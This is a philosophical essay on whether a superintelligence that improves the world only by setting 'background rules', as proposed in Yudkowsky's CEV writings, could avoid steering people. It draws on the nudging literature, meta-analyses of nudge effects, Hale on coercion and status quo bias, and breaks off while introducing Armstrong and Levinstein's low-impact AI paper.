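# The absence of a neutral baseline when a superintelligence sets background rules

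## What does it mean for a superintelligence to help by setting background rules?

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than any human. People who ask how one might benefit humanity often assume that it could also change physical and social conditions on a large scale. Suppose such an agent wants to reduce illness. It could watch over everyone and cure each person's disease as it arises. Or it could change the rules that govern how people age and fall ill, and then leave them to live their lives under the new rules.

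A background rule is a general regularity that people live under and can learn. It may work like a law of nature, as ageing does, or like a social institution, as inheritance does. A superintelligence that changed how ageing works for everyone would be setting a background rule, whereas curing people one at a time would be case-by-case intervention, meaning action fitted to a particular person or event. Some writers on AI have hoped that a superintelligence could improve the world through background rules alone, without running anybody's life. But any set of rules favours some outcomes over others, so whoever picks the rules seems to be steering people already.

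### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of the hope comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It is a side remark in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay on what goal programmers should give a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that the machine should act on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

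In Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A respects his decision without giving him what he wants. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose without such mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to do this for everybody, act where the extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and leave options open where they diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online reference article, gives an example of each case. Nearly everyone might want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips, while people might never agree about pizza toppings, so the machine should prevent the first and leave the second alone. The article also warns that CEV is far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at such a machine.

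### Rules like those of nature

CEV on its own does not settle what form the machine's help should take. If enough extrapolated wishes agreed on it, the machine might arrange every life in detail. In a short passage on what would make such a future a "Nice Place To Live", Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition should instead choose "a small set of universal background rules" and leave the details of individual lives alone. He adds that the rules should work in the open, so that people can understand, predict and manipulate their world, and that there should be few enough for a human being to learn them all in reasonable time. He says such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

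Yudkowsky describes the rules as "apparent behaviors of Nature, not legal regulations". His example of one already in force is ageing, in which people grow weaker and sicker over time, slowly lose neurons, and die. No official enforces this, and nobody can appeal against it. People learn about it in childhood and plan around it when they decide when to have children or how much to save. Yudkowsky adds that he would prefer the exact opposite, so the example also shows why someone might want to replace a background rule.

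Yet he kept all of this out of the AI's starting design. He separates the "initial dynamic", the process that programmers build and switch on, from the "auxiliary dynamics" that might make the resulting world good to live in. The initial dynamic is meant only to find out what humanity wants, and background rules are his guess at part of the answer. He gives seven reasons for the separation. One, half a joke, is that auxiliary dynamics are too much fun to speculate about. They also make the design more complex, and because they are guesses, they add chances of error. They are means to an end, and they matter only if people want to live in a world run on their extrapolated volition. A decent initial dynamic should be able to work them out unaided. The remaining reason, which bears most directly on rules, is that auxiliary dynamics tend to be one-way, since removing them later is harder than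 adding them later.

So the proposal is a prediction about what an idealised humanity would choose, and the person making it refuses to build it into the superintelligence. Whether the refusal helps depends on what a procedure for choosing rules can do that a fixed set of rules cannot.

Yudkowsky also wanted to limit how open the machine would be. He guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" for civilisation, with the machine neither doing humanity's work nor deciding its future. He also thought that a CEV which argued with people, or even displayed its internal reasoning, would hurt them, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He asked for one that would "shut up and help". The demand for openness therefore covers the rules but not the reasons behind them. People would know how ageing now works without knowing why the superintelligence chose that version of it.

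Yudkowsky returned to this idea in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions written in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. The superintelligence he imagines sets up a world that works by better rules, then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally disappears when nobody needs it any more. His motive is partly personal, as he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He also appeals to a finding in psychology that people are happier when they direct their own lives. He again rules out programming this preference directly into the machine, because it is only one person's thought.

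In the same list he takes up the charge that such a machine would be "a God to rule over us all". He answers that this description would be fair only if ageing and death already counted as rule by a malevolent god. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. People who complain of a god are objecting to someone choosing the rules they live under, and as far as anyone knows, nobody chose ageing. A new rule about ageing would be chosen by someone who could have chosen differently.

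### Two harms of strong help

Yudkowsky gave his fullest argument for background rules in *Free to Optimize* (2009), which asks how a much stronger agent can help a weaker one without damaging it. In his account, helping someone means pushing their future in roughly the direction they are already pushing it. No human helper can find and use every connection between another person's actions and the results, but a superintelligence might.

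He names two harms to guard against:

- Help can be so strong that it removes the links between a good outcome and the person's own choices.
- People can believe help to be so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength.

He says the nearest thing in ordinary experience is a parent who helps too much. Children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still have plenty they could do, but some never become strong because they need to do so little.

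Since the loss of pressure depends on what people believe, a machine might try to hide its help by announcing that it will not step in, then doing so anyway when things go badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just feel that they do, and a machine that respected that wish could not fool them. He is also wary of altering people so that they stay energetic even when they expect rescue, and would rather change their environments before altering their minds. The loss of the link between choice and outcome interests him more philosophically, and he explores it through an AI that gives someone $250 because it predicts that this will bring the person's total to $1 million.

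Yudkowsky's solution starts from a contrast between gods and gravity. If anything in the world resembles a god, people will try to pray to it, as they do even where there may be no god. But nobody prays to gravity to ignore an aeroplane. People understand how gravity works and that it does not adapt itself to the needs of individuals, so they study it and use it for their own purposes. One way for a superintelligence to help, then, would be to give people a world with improved rules, stable and understandable enough that they can "optimize their own futures together". Yudkowsky says this "may or may not be the best way of helping", but he has yet to think of a form of help less poisonous to human beings.

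The contrast bears on both harms. Whether an aeroplane flies or crashes depends on whether the engineer got the wing right, because no third party steps in to correct mistakes. And since pleading can't change the rule, nobody has a reason to sit and wait for an exception.

Fixed, clear rules protect motivation less well than they protect the link between choice and outcome. A trust fund can be stable and well understood, paying out on the same terms whatever the heir does with the day. One reader of the essay commented that they would lose all motivation to work if they learned that the rules were easier than independent life. So the content of the rules also matters, including how much they give people for nothing.

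Another commenter doubted that improved rules could be as simple as gravity, which physics can state in a few symbols. The basic equations of physics have no terms for bodies or frailty, and enforcing a rule such as "people do not grow frail" might take something intelligent working all the time. People could then find themselves living in a world controlled by an alien mind, though a fairly friendly one. A reply held that humans need to be able to understand only the rules, not the process that produces them. A further comment said that judges' thinking is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism but easier for people to predict, because people can think similar thoughts themselves.

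That seems a fair defence of the word "apparent" in the 2004 passage. The rules have to look like nature to those who live under them. But this fits poorly with the 2008 picture, in which the machine fades and then vanishes, because the machine may have to stay if a rule needs intelligence to maintain it.

The demand that people be able to learn the rules is easier to make concrete. At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says modern legal systems fail to meet it because no one person can know all the regulations. A commenter on the essay proposes a constitutional test that one person should be able to read the complete law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night.

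In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his essays on what would make a future worth living in, Yudkowsky proposes that the world should work by stable rules that are the same for everyone. A superintelligence would help through "a good initial choice of rules" rather than by putting pressure on individual lives. It would do its work before people act under the rules, and could put into choosing them all the foresight it might otherwise have used to manage people one by one.

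### Terms from the debate on nudging

Economists and philosophers have spent nearly two decades arguing about a much smaller case of the same kind. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, retell the standard example. Carolyn directs food services for a large school system and knows that pupils tend to choose whatever is most visible. She can arrange the food for the pupils' benefit, for profit, or at random, but she has to arrange it somehow.

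Ivanković and Moles distinguish several terms that writers often conflate. A choice environment is any setting that affects what people choose, whether or not anyone planned it. Choice architecture is the deliberate arrangement of a choice environment by someone who knows how it will affect choices. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing economic incentives. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but placing desserts in a separate location may not be if fetching them becomes too much trouble. Libertarian paternalism is the view of the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that institutions may steer people towards what those people themselves judge to be good for them, while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

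A neutral baseline would be a starting arrangement that favours no outcome. We could measure interference against it. Carolyn would interfere with her pupils to the extent that her layout led them to take different food than they would under the neutral one. If she used the neutral layout, she would not interfere at all. Thaler and Sunstein reply that every layout influences the pupils in some way. They conclude that because some arrangement must influence choices, it is permissible to arrange them deliberately. Philosophers call this the inevitability argument.

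Sunstein (2015) extends the point beyond canteens in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*: "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather". He says the same of customs and traditions, and concludes that it is pointless to object to nudging as such. In the stricter vocabulary of Ivanković and Moles, the weather is a choice environment but not choice architecture, because nobody arranged it. Critics of nudging rely on that difference. They accept that unplanned surroundings affect people, but object to surroundings that someone has arranged for that effect. The difference is harder to maintain if a superintelligence has power over the weather or ageing, because it could then deliberately arrange natural conditions too.

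Background rules are not nudges, because a nudge must be easy to avoid. A pupil who dislikes Carolyn's canteen layout can reach past the fruit, but nobody can avoid a law of nature, and changing one alters what people are able to do as well as what they are inclined to do. The canteen example's reasoning about neutrality still applies to background rules, and with more force, because people cannot opt out of them.

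### The objection in outline

Yudkowsky had met a version of this reasoning before. In 2004 he wrote of the programmers that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he accepted that their choices would make huge differences whether they liked it or not. The exchange was sharper in the discussion below the 2008 list. Hanson, to judge from the replies, argued that even a very abstract wish about what an AI should value is somebody's wish, and that many people would regard acting on it as an act of war. Yudkowsky appears to have replied that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, and to have put the idea that "I choose not to control you" is a form of control in the same class.

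The retort works against anyone who thinks that all choices on behalf of others are equally tyrannical. The objection from the nudging debate needs a weaker claim. Washington was no tyrant, and the constitution he supported still favoured some people's plans over other people's. In steps, the objection runs:

1. Every set of background rules shapes outcomes. Under any one set, some lives and projects go better, and others worse, than they would have gone under another.
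2. Once a superintelligence is able to change the rules, someone must select which ones hold, even if the selection is to keep the present ones.
3. Selecting the rules is therefore itself an intervention in people's lives. A superintelligence that never acts on any particular person has still intervened, at the design stage.

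## Why does every set of rules affect how lives turn out?

Carolyn's problem in the school canteen has appeared in several versions. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, set it in a company cafeteria and gave the director a malicious option, the order of food that would make her customers as obese as possible. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, moved the case to a city's schools and gave the director five options:

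- Make the pupils as well off as possible, all things considered.
- Put the food in a random order.
- Try to get the pupils to take what they would choose on their own.
- Sell the most from whichever suppliers offer the largest bribes.
- Maximise profits.

They favour the first option. They dismiss the bribes as corrupt and doubt that a school should seek profit at the expense of its pupils' health. A random order might scatter the parts of a salad along the whole line. The remaining option, which seems the least intrusive because the director would add no preference of her own, is to give the pupils what they would choose by themselves. She has no such choice to copy, because her experiments showed that what the pupils choose depends on the order of the food.

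*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Patients are far more likely to accept an operation when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead. Both statements describe the same facts, so it is hard to say which response shows what the patient really wants.

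People still have preferences of their own. A child who hates broccoli will leave it wherever Carolyn puts it, and Thaler and Sunstein accept that most people will sometimes choose the same thing from any starting point. The layout hardly matters in those cases. But when it does affect what pupils choose, Carolyn can't decide on a layout by asking what they would have chosen without one.

### Four claims about what is inevitable

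Thaler and Sunstein conclude from their cafeteria example that some form of paternalism is unavoidable. Sunstein later wrote in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that both nudges and choice architecture are inevitable. Ivanković and Moles think statements like these conflate four claims, about paternalism, nudging, choice architecture and the influence of surroundings.

Paternalism is avoidable. Carolyn can arrange the food for profit or at random, and she isn't trying to improve anybody's life in either case. Thaler and Sunstein seem to deny this only because they use the word in two ways. They define a paternalistic policy as one selected with the goal of making people better off. Two pages later they write of "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices", which is hard to avoid. But in that looser sense, a director who tries to fatten her customers is also a paternalist.

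Nudging is also avoidable. On Thaler and Sunstein's account, a nudge makes people better off by their own judgment, so anyone who can avoid paternalism can avoid nudging. Many writers drop that condition: a standard example of a nudge is a default rule for organ donation, which mainly benefits someone other than the donor. Even without the condition, a nudge has to be easy to resist, so Carolyn could avoid nudging by choosing a cafeteria layout that is hard to resist.

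Choice architecture is avoidable too, at least for people who don't know what their arrangements do. A manager who put the food wherever it fitted, without ever thinking about the effects, would influence the pupils without being a choice architect. Ivanković and Moles do argue that choice architecture is inevitable for people who can reliably predict what every available layout will do, but their argument depends on that foresight.

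That leaves the influence of surroundings, which really is inevitable. Ivanković and Moles call this true but trivial, because critics of nudging accept it and still object to deliberate steering. Hansen and Jespersen's *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), for instance, argues that policy-makers take on responsibilities when they intervene intentionally.

Some arrangement is unavoidable, but that doesn't show that anyone should steer people towards their own welfare. A cafeteria manager could use the same fact to justify putting food wherever it makes money. To justify putting fruit at eye level, we need a reason to prefer health to profit. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the alternatives to helping people look so unattractive. That may well be right, but it is an argument about aims, and it needs a defence wherever people disagree about aims. Similarly, a superintelligence that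 wanted everyone to live for centuries could not justify a rule to that effect merely by pointing out that some rule about ageing has to hold.

### How much do arrangements change behaviour?

Some of the best-known evidence that the unavoidable influence of rules can also be large comes from American retirement savings plans called 401(k)s. Most employers give new employees some information and a form, and employees join only if they complete the form. Others provide the same information but use automatic enrolment, which enrols everyone who does not opt out. Employees have the same options either way. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an employer that switched to automatic enrolment, and Thaler and Sunstein report that initial enrolment rose from 49 percent to 86 percent.

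Where the employer also contributes, most employees join eventually under either system, so part of the default's effect is on when they start to save. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that the default may influence employees because they take it as a sign that someone has thought about what suits most people, or just because they put off the effort of changing it.

An employer who wanted to stay out of the decision could remove the default and require every employee to answer yes or no. James Choi and colleagues found that more employees enrolled under this rule than with an opt-in form, but fewer than with automatic enrolment. Each rule therefore leads to a different level of saving, even the one that looks most like leaving people alone. Thaler and Sunstein remark that no law of nature sets contributions at zero for an employee who does nothing.

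The evidence for nudges in general is weaker. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). Most studies of nudging had reported a positive effect, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), but we would expect that if journals tended to reject studies that found no effect. Mertens and colleagues detected such publication bias and judged it moderate.

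In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues judged the bias severe. They reanalysed the same data with a set of statistical models, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the data. Some models estimate how much more likely certain results were to be published than others. Other models check whether imprecise studies report larger effects, as they would if only their luckier results were published. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0 to 0.14. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study.

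Effects vary widely around these averages. Maier and colleagues found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information or help people carry out a decision. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, so it remains unclear whether such changes have any effect on average. Effects varied within almost every group, and some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in their own reply to Mertens and colleagues, titled *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

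Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) got around the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete trial records of two "nudge units", teams that test behavioural policies for governments. Across 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, the nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Even a complete set of trials can mislead if researchers choose which outcomes to emphasise within each one. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) tested the nudge-unit data for this in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*. Models that assumed some selective reporting fitted better than models that did not, by about three to one in their broadest comparison, and the results most likely to be missing were those where a nudge had backfired. Maier and colleagues call this evidence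 suggestive but not conclusive.

A more recent and much larger analysis also points to small average effects. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) gathered 838 effects from 269 earlier meta-analyses, which covered 6,327 randomised trials and more than nine million people. The average effect was 0.173 before adjusting for publication bias and 0.063 (interval 0.044 to 0.08) afterwards, with a lot of variation they could not explain. They included financial incentives and decision-making training as well as nudges, so the figure does not isolate nudging.

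This evidence would weaken the objection to background rules if the objection rested only on Carolyn's layout. Someone could accept that every layout has some influence but reply that most have so little that they are effectively neutral. The pension results make that reply harder to believe for defaults, but defaults are only one kind of nudge.

### Can people reason past the influence?

The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell raised another objection to the inevitability argument in 2005. He argued that surroundings influence people only insofar as those people "remain subject to these irrational influences" (quoted in Ivanković and Moles), and that people can escape them. For example, asking people to give reasons for their choices can reduce the effect of describing the same option as a gain or as a loss. If Mitchell is right, Carolyn could teach her pupils to think about what they eat, and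 the layout would no longer steer them.

Ivanković and Moles answer with a story about limited attention. Carolyn puts up posters explaining how the layout affects people, and tells her staff to prompt pupils to think about their reasons. Jeff, who is in his last year, studies the posters for several days and takes the advice. Then exams and his social life take up his attention, he stops noticing the prompts, and the layout influences him again. Better prompts wouldn't solve this, because Jeff would meet similar ones in many other places and couldn't stop to reflect at all of them. Ivanković and Moles don't deny that people can overcome these influences, or that helping them would be good, but they argue that no one can do it everywhere.

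Even people who notice an influence may give in to it. Thaler once taught in a room whose doors had large wooden handles and opened outwards. Students who left early pulled the handles, because large handles look made for pulling. After he pointed this out, the whole class would watch each student who left early, and most of those students still pulled. Sunstein and Thaler add that doctors, who ought to know better, respond to the framing of survival rates much as patients do.

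*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review article, casts doubt on the idea that careful thought protects people from nudges. It reports that susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or whether they know about the nudge. This counts against Mitchell's remedy, but it also suggests that nudges have little power to push people where they don't want to go.

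Even given the limits of Jeff's attention, Mitchell is right that a layout's influence depends on a human weakness. Thaler and Sunstein agree that fully rational employees would pick the best pension option whatever the default, at least when the stakes were high. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz call such imaginary people "Econs" and say that the details of a menu would not matter to them. A superintelligence might be able to give everyone as much attention and self-control as they liked, and the argument from the canteen would then be much weaker.

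### From nudges to background rules

Background rules influence even people who have no such weakness. When Carolyn moves the cake to a lower shelf, the pupils can still have cake at the same price, and an Econ who wants some will take it. A background rule, by contrast, changes what people can do or the consequences of doing it. If sugar no longer damaged anyone's teeth or heart, the Econ would have a good reason to eat more cake. People who think clearly are harder to nudge but respond more accurately to a change in the rules. The small average effects in the nudging studies are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a background rule would affect behaviour.

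Rules also affect people by changing what others do. Even if a person's wants and behavior stay the same, her life can change because everyone around her acts differently. Carolyn's layout can have a small effect of this kind, if it leads someone else to take the last piece of fruit, but a rule that applies to everyone has a much larger one.

Law offers cases in between. Sunstein and Thaler point out that governments provide starting points every day through contract law and tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Like a pension default, many contract rules apply only if the parties haven't agreed on something else. But a pedestrian can't negotiate in advance with every driver who might hit her. The rule on who pays for an accident sets part of the cost of driving, so even drivers who understand the rule perfectly will adjust how much care they take.

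Thaler and Sunstein suggest that when influence seems absent, it is usually because the starting point looks so natural that people don't notice its effects. Ageing is among the most natural-looking starting points.

### If ageing became optional

Suppose a superintelligence changes the rules so that any adult can stop ageing for free and resume ageing at any time. People can still die in accidents. The superintelligence doesn't recommend either choice, and nobody has to accept the offer.

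The effects on careers would be large. Ten years of training takes up a quarter of a forty-year working life, but only a fortieth of a four-hundred-year one. Someone who would once have thought it absurd to begin training as a surgeon at fifty would have good reason to consider it. Getting a post afterwards might be harder. An organisation with 1,000 posts, whose holders each stay for forty years, fills an average of 25 a year. If they stayed for four hundred years, it would fill two or three. An ambitious young person might do better to start something new than to wait for a professor to leave. Pensions would lose much of their purpose, so it would matter much less how employers set the default for them.

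Families would change too. Ageing now gives women a deadline for having children. If the new rule also preserved fertility, people could become parents at thirty, at ninety, or both, and siblings might be born a century apart. The size of the population would depend on how many children people chose to have. A country of 80 million in which everyone lives to eighty, and births match deaths, has a million births a year. If everyone lived to eight hundred, a million births a year would eventually mean 800 million inhabitants. People could accept the crowding or have far fewer children. The superintelligence would have created a new problem for them, even though it left them to decide how to respond.

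Old age now ends the power of dictators whom nobody can remove, judges who hold office for life, and owners of great fortunes. Under the new rule, a ruler who avoided accidents and coups could stay in power indefinitely. Countries could respond with term limits, but the people already in office would be best placed to block them.

The lives of those who refused the offer would change too. A woman who went on ageing might compete for work with people who had a century of experience. Her children might plead with her to change her mind. Her death from old age, which nobody would have had to explain under the old rule, would be partly her decision under the new one.

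Much would also depend on details that the phrase "ageing is optional" leaves open. One version might stop physical decline but leave the age of menopause unchanged. Women who wanted children would then face the same deadline as before, inside a much longer life, and men would not. A version that also removed this deadline would give everyone the same choice of whether to age, but it would lead to very different relations between the sexes.

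Some of these guesses could be wrong. People might tire of their jobs after sixty years and give them up gladly. But it is hard to think of any response that would leave careers, families and power as they are now. Even a rule that improved every life would favour some people over others, because another rule could have spread the gains differently and left some people better off.

### If the rules of inheritance changed

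Inheritance is a social rule, so people could in principle change it without a superintelligence. Suppose a family owns 1,000 hectares of farmland and each heir has three children. If the eldest child inherits everything, one person still owns all 1,000 hectares after three generations. If the children inherit equally and nobody buys or sells land, 27 people own about 37 hectares each. Under a third rule, all property would go into a common fund when its owner died, and the fund would pay an equal sum to everyone who reached adulthood.

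Each version of the inheritance rule affects what work people do, although none of them assigns anyone a job. Where the eldest inherits, the younger children have to find another living, perhaps in a town or an army. Equal division lets all of them stay on the land for a generation or two, until the farms become too small to support a household. The common fund would give a labourer's child the same start as a landowner's child, and both could afford to turn down a bad job.

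Relations within families would also differ. A parent who is free to write a will can reward the child who stays at home and cut off the one who marries against the parent's wishes. Fixed shares remove most of that leverage. Under the common fund, parents would have less reason to save for their children and more reason to spend money on them early, for example on schooling, because the fund could not take money already spent.

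Large estates that pass undivided from one heir to the next can dominate a district for centuries, because most people there depend on the owner for work or housing. Equal division gradually ends that dependence. The common fund would end it faster, but whoever managed the fund would control a great deal of wealth.

The rules on ageing and inheritance would also affect each other. Equal division breaks up estates only when their owners die. If ageing became optional, a landowner could keep her 1,000 hectares for centuries, and her three children, who could otherwise each have expected a third, might never inherit anything. The law of inheritance would no longer break up large estates, even though the superintelligence had not changed it.

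## Can the present world, inaction or chance serve as a neutral baseline?

The examples of ageing and inheritance compared each rule with other possible rules. Someone could reply that one arrangement is neutral, and that the others count as steering only because they depart from it. If such an arrangement exists, a superintelligence could adopt it and truthfully say that it favoured no outcome. The candidates are the present world, the world as it would have been without the superintelligence, whatever happens if the superintelligence does nothing from now on, and rules it picks at random.

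### The world as it stands

Nobody designed the present world as a whole, and people know its rules and have built their lives around them. A superintelligence that left every rule unchanged would seem to take nobody's side.

American judges once reasoned similarly about the economy. In 1895 New York banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down the limit 5–4, ruling that it violated liberty of contract, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts. According to *Against Lochner* (2018), the justices suspected the state of helping workers at their employers' expense. In another case of the period, the Court said government should not level "inequalities of fortune".

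According to Bernstein's (2003) summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein's 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy* argued that the justices treated a market shaped by judge-made law as part of nature and measured state action against that baseline. A law that moved money from employers to bakers then looked like interference, while the older law that helped set the bakers' wages did not. Bernstein disputes the history. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, admitted that his article was not a work of legal history, though he found Bernstein's picture of the Court incomplete. Whatever the justices believed, property and contract are legal rules, and a state could have had different ones.

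Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, had worked out this point in detail. The economist Thomas Nixon Carver thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that the government also stops people who use no force. Someone who eats a stranger's peanuts attacks nobody, but the law requires him to get the owner's permission, and the owner can charge five cents for it.

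Hale then imagines a worker who owns nothing and refuses every employer's terms. No law forbids him to eat in general, but property law forbids him to eat any of the food that exists, because all of it belongs to someone else. He can't grow his own food or make goods to sell, because the land and machines he would need also have owners. Property law therefore pushes him into working for wages, though no statute orders him to. Workers can exert pressure of their own by withholding their labour, a power that Hale says does not come from the law. He calls all of this coercion but insists that he does not mean the word as a condemnation. He claims that people's incomes depend on how much pressure they can put on one another, and that the law distributes much of that power.

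Hale illustrates the problem of where to start counting with a streetcar conductor who hands $4.95 to one passenger and five cents to another. This looks like favouritism only if we ignore that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Similarly, a tax that takes nearly everything from one man and nothing from another looks grossly unfair if we start counting when the tax falls due. Hale starts earlier, when the law gave the first man the rights that produced his income.

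People's reliance on the present rules gives a superintelligence a reason to change them gradually, or only for people not yet born, but it doesn't make those rules neutral. A family that paid full price for its farm has a better complaint when it loses the land than a family that got it for nothing. Hale thinks this argument has weight, but he notes that the law applies it selectively. The law leaves owners exposed to competition, rising costs and falling demand, and it doesn't protect someone who acquired a skill at great cost and can't find work. It couldn't protect everyone, because keeping up the value of railway shares may mean charging more to the people who send goods by rail.

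People may also favour the present rules just because they already exist. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call such a preference status quo bias when it is irrational. In one study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had reliable service, and another had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2 percent preferred to keep their service and only 5.7 percent chose the second group's. In the second group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep theirs and 5.8 percent chose the first group's.

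Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. Their main example is intelligence, but *Reversal test*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, applies it to lifespan. When someone says that longer human lives would be bad overall, the test is to ask her whether shorter lives would be good. If she says that those would be bad too, she must believe that the present lifespan is better than any other close to it. Few possible lifespans have that property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one did, and she needs to explain why she thinks it does.

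She may have one, as Bostrom and Ord accept. The change itself might be disruptive, even if people would be better off once they got used to it. To deal with this, they add a second test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and doctors can offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy. Most people would approve of the therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody prevents it. Anyone who would let it rise seems to have no objection to higher intelligence in itself.

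The test is harder to apply to inheritance, because inheritance rules don't vary along a single scale. For example, a move from equal shares towards a common fund has no obvious opposite. Even if the present lifespan passed the test, that would show only that it was a good lifespan, which is already a judgment about outcomes.

Defenders of tradition have the kind of explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for. Edmund Burke, and later Friedrich Hayek, argued that old institutions carry knowledge that no single reformer has, because people have adjusted them to circumstances over generations. Carver argued more simply that officials would probably direct industry worse than markets do, without claiming that markets do it in the best conceivable way. Hale saw much force in this but pointed out that officials sometimes have to decide. When a railway carries several kinds of goods on the same track,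 a commission may have to settle how much each kind pays towards the shared costs. It can't look up the market value of each service, because that value depends on the commission's decision. Carolyn had the same trouble when she tried to copy what her pupils would have chosen without a layout.

Carver's argument depends on the reformer being incompetent, and a superintelligence might not be. Burke's is harder to dismiss, since even a very intelligent reformer could overlook what a custom does. But rules can last a long time without being good for the people under them. Leaving all the land to the eldest child kept estates whole for centuries but gave the younger children no land. Natural selection favored bodies that left more descendants, and it acts only weakly on what happens to people in old age. If inherited arrangements contain knowledge, a superintelligence should study them before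 it changes them, and it may decide to leave some alone because they work well.

### Nature under someone's power

Hale's argument covers property and contract, which people made, but not ageing. He distinguishes pressure that comes from other people's wills from "impersonal coercion by the facts of nature". An employer who raises wages to stop his workers from leaving is yielding to their will, while a slave owner who feeds his slaves because hungry people work badly is responding only to a fact of nature. If ageing is simply a fact of nature, growing old does not put people under anyone's power.

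Andreas Schmidt's *Power to nudge* (2017) uses the term "alien control" for the kind of power that worries critics of nudging. An agent has alien control over a person if it can influence that person's life and the person does not control this power. Nature isn't an agent, so it can't have alien control over anyone. In *Expanding the Nudge* (2014), Grill denies that any choice context in an artificial environment is morally neutral, but allows that untouched wilderness may have a special quality because nothing in it is an attempt to influence us.

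But on Schmidt's definition, alien control means having the power, whether or not the agent uses it. Unless people control what it does, a superintelligence has that power over everyone from the day it becomes able to change ageing. Ageing would then continue at its discretion. Hale's property owners are in a similar position. They didn't write the law, but each of them can lift its prohibition for anyone who meets his terms, so the prohibition stays in force at his discretion.

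Still, the superintelligence didn't cause ageing, and many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than walking past one who has fallen in, even if the stranger drowns either way. On this view, introducing a new rule that killed a thousand people would be worse than leaving in place an old rule that killed the same number. So the present world would keep a special standing even after someone gained the power to change it.

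That standing does not make inaction neutral. A passer-by who could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button, without risk or sacrifice, does something terribly wrong if she walks on. A superintelligence that could end the frailty of old age as easily would also do something terribly wrong if it did not, unless it had a good reason to refrain. The appeal of leaving nature alone may also rest partly on a mistake. Bostrom and Ord mention research on omission bias, in which people prefer a harmful outcome caused by an omission to a less harmful one caused by an action, even when no moral rule against acting seems to be involved.

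The distinction between doing and allowing becomes harder to apply once the superintelligence has acted. Hale describes a driver who legally starts a car and then fails to brake before it hits someone. We say that he "ran over" the victim, which sounds like an act, though his offence was a failure to act. Similarly, if a superintelligence changed how people age and then did nothing when the new rule began to hurt them, it could hardly claim that it had only allowed the harm.

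Ending a new rule raises a further difficulty, because it could count as either doing harm or allowing it. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), argues that someone who stops giving aid that depends on her continued effort may only be letting people die, but that she kills them if she takes away aid that would have lasted without her. By that test, a superintelligence that ended its own rule against frailty might be allowing harm if the rule needed constant upkeep and doing harm if it ran by itself, though people who grew frail again would probably not care about the difference.

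### The world without the superintelligence

If the present world isn't neutral because a superintelligence already has power over it, perhaps the baseline should be a world that never contained one. A superintelligence that left everyone with the life they would have had without it would seem to have had no effect. Comparisons like this are common. A court that awards damages tries to put the victim where she would have been without the accident. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), lets people take unowned things as long as nobody ends up worse off than if the things had stayed open for everyone to use. He admitted that how to set this baseline needed more investigation than he could give it.

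Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein tried to make the comparison precise in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), a paper on machines that change the world as little as possible. They compare the world in which a machine switches on with one in which an unlikely event stops it from switching on. Since the event is small and happens at a known moment, both worlds share the same history until then.

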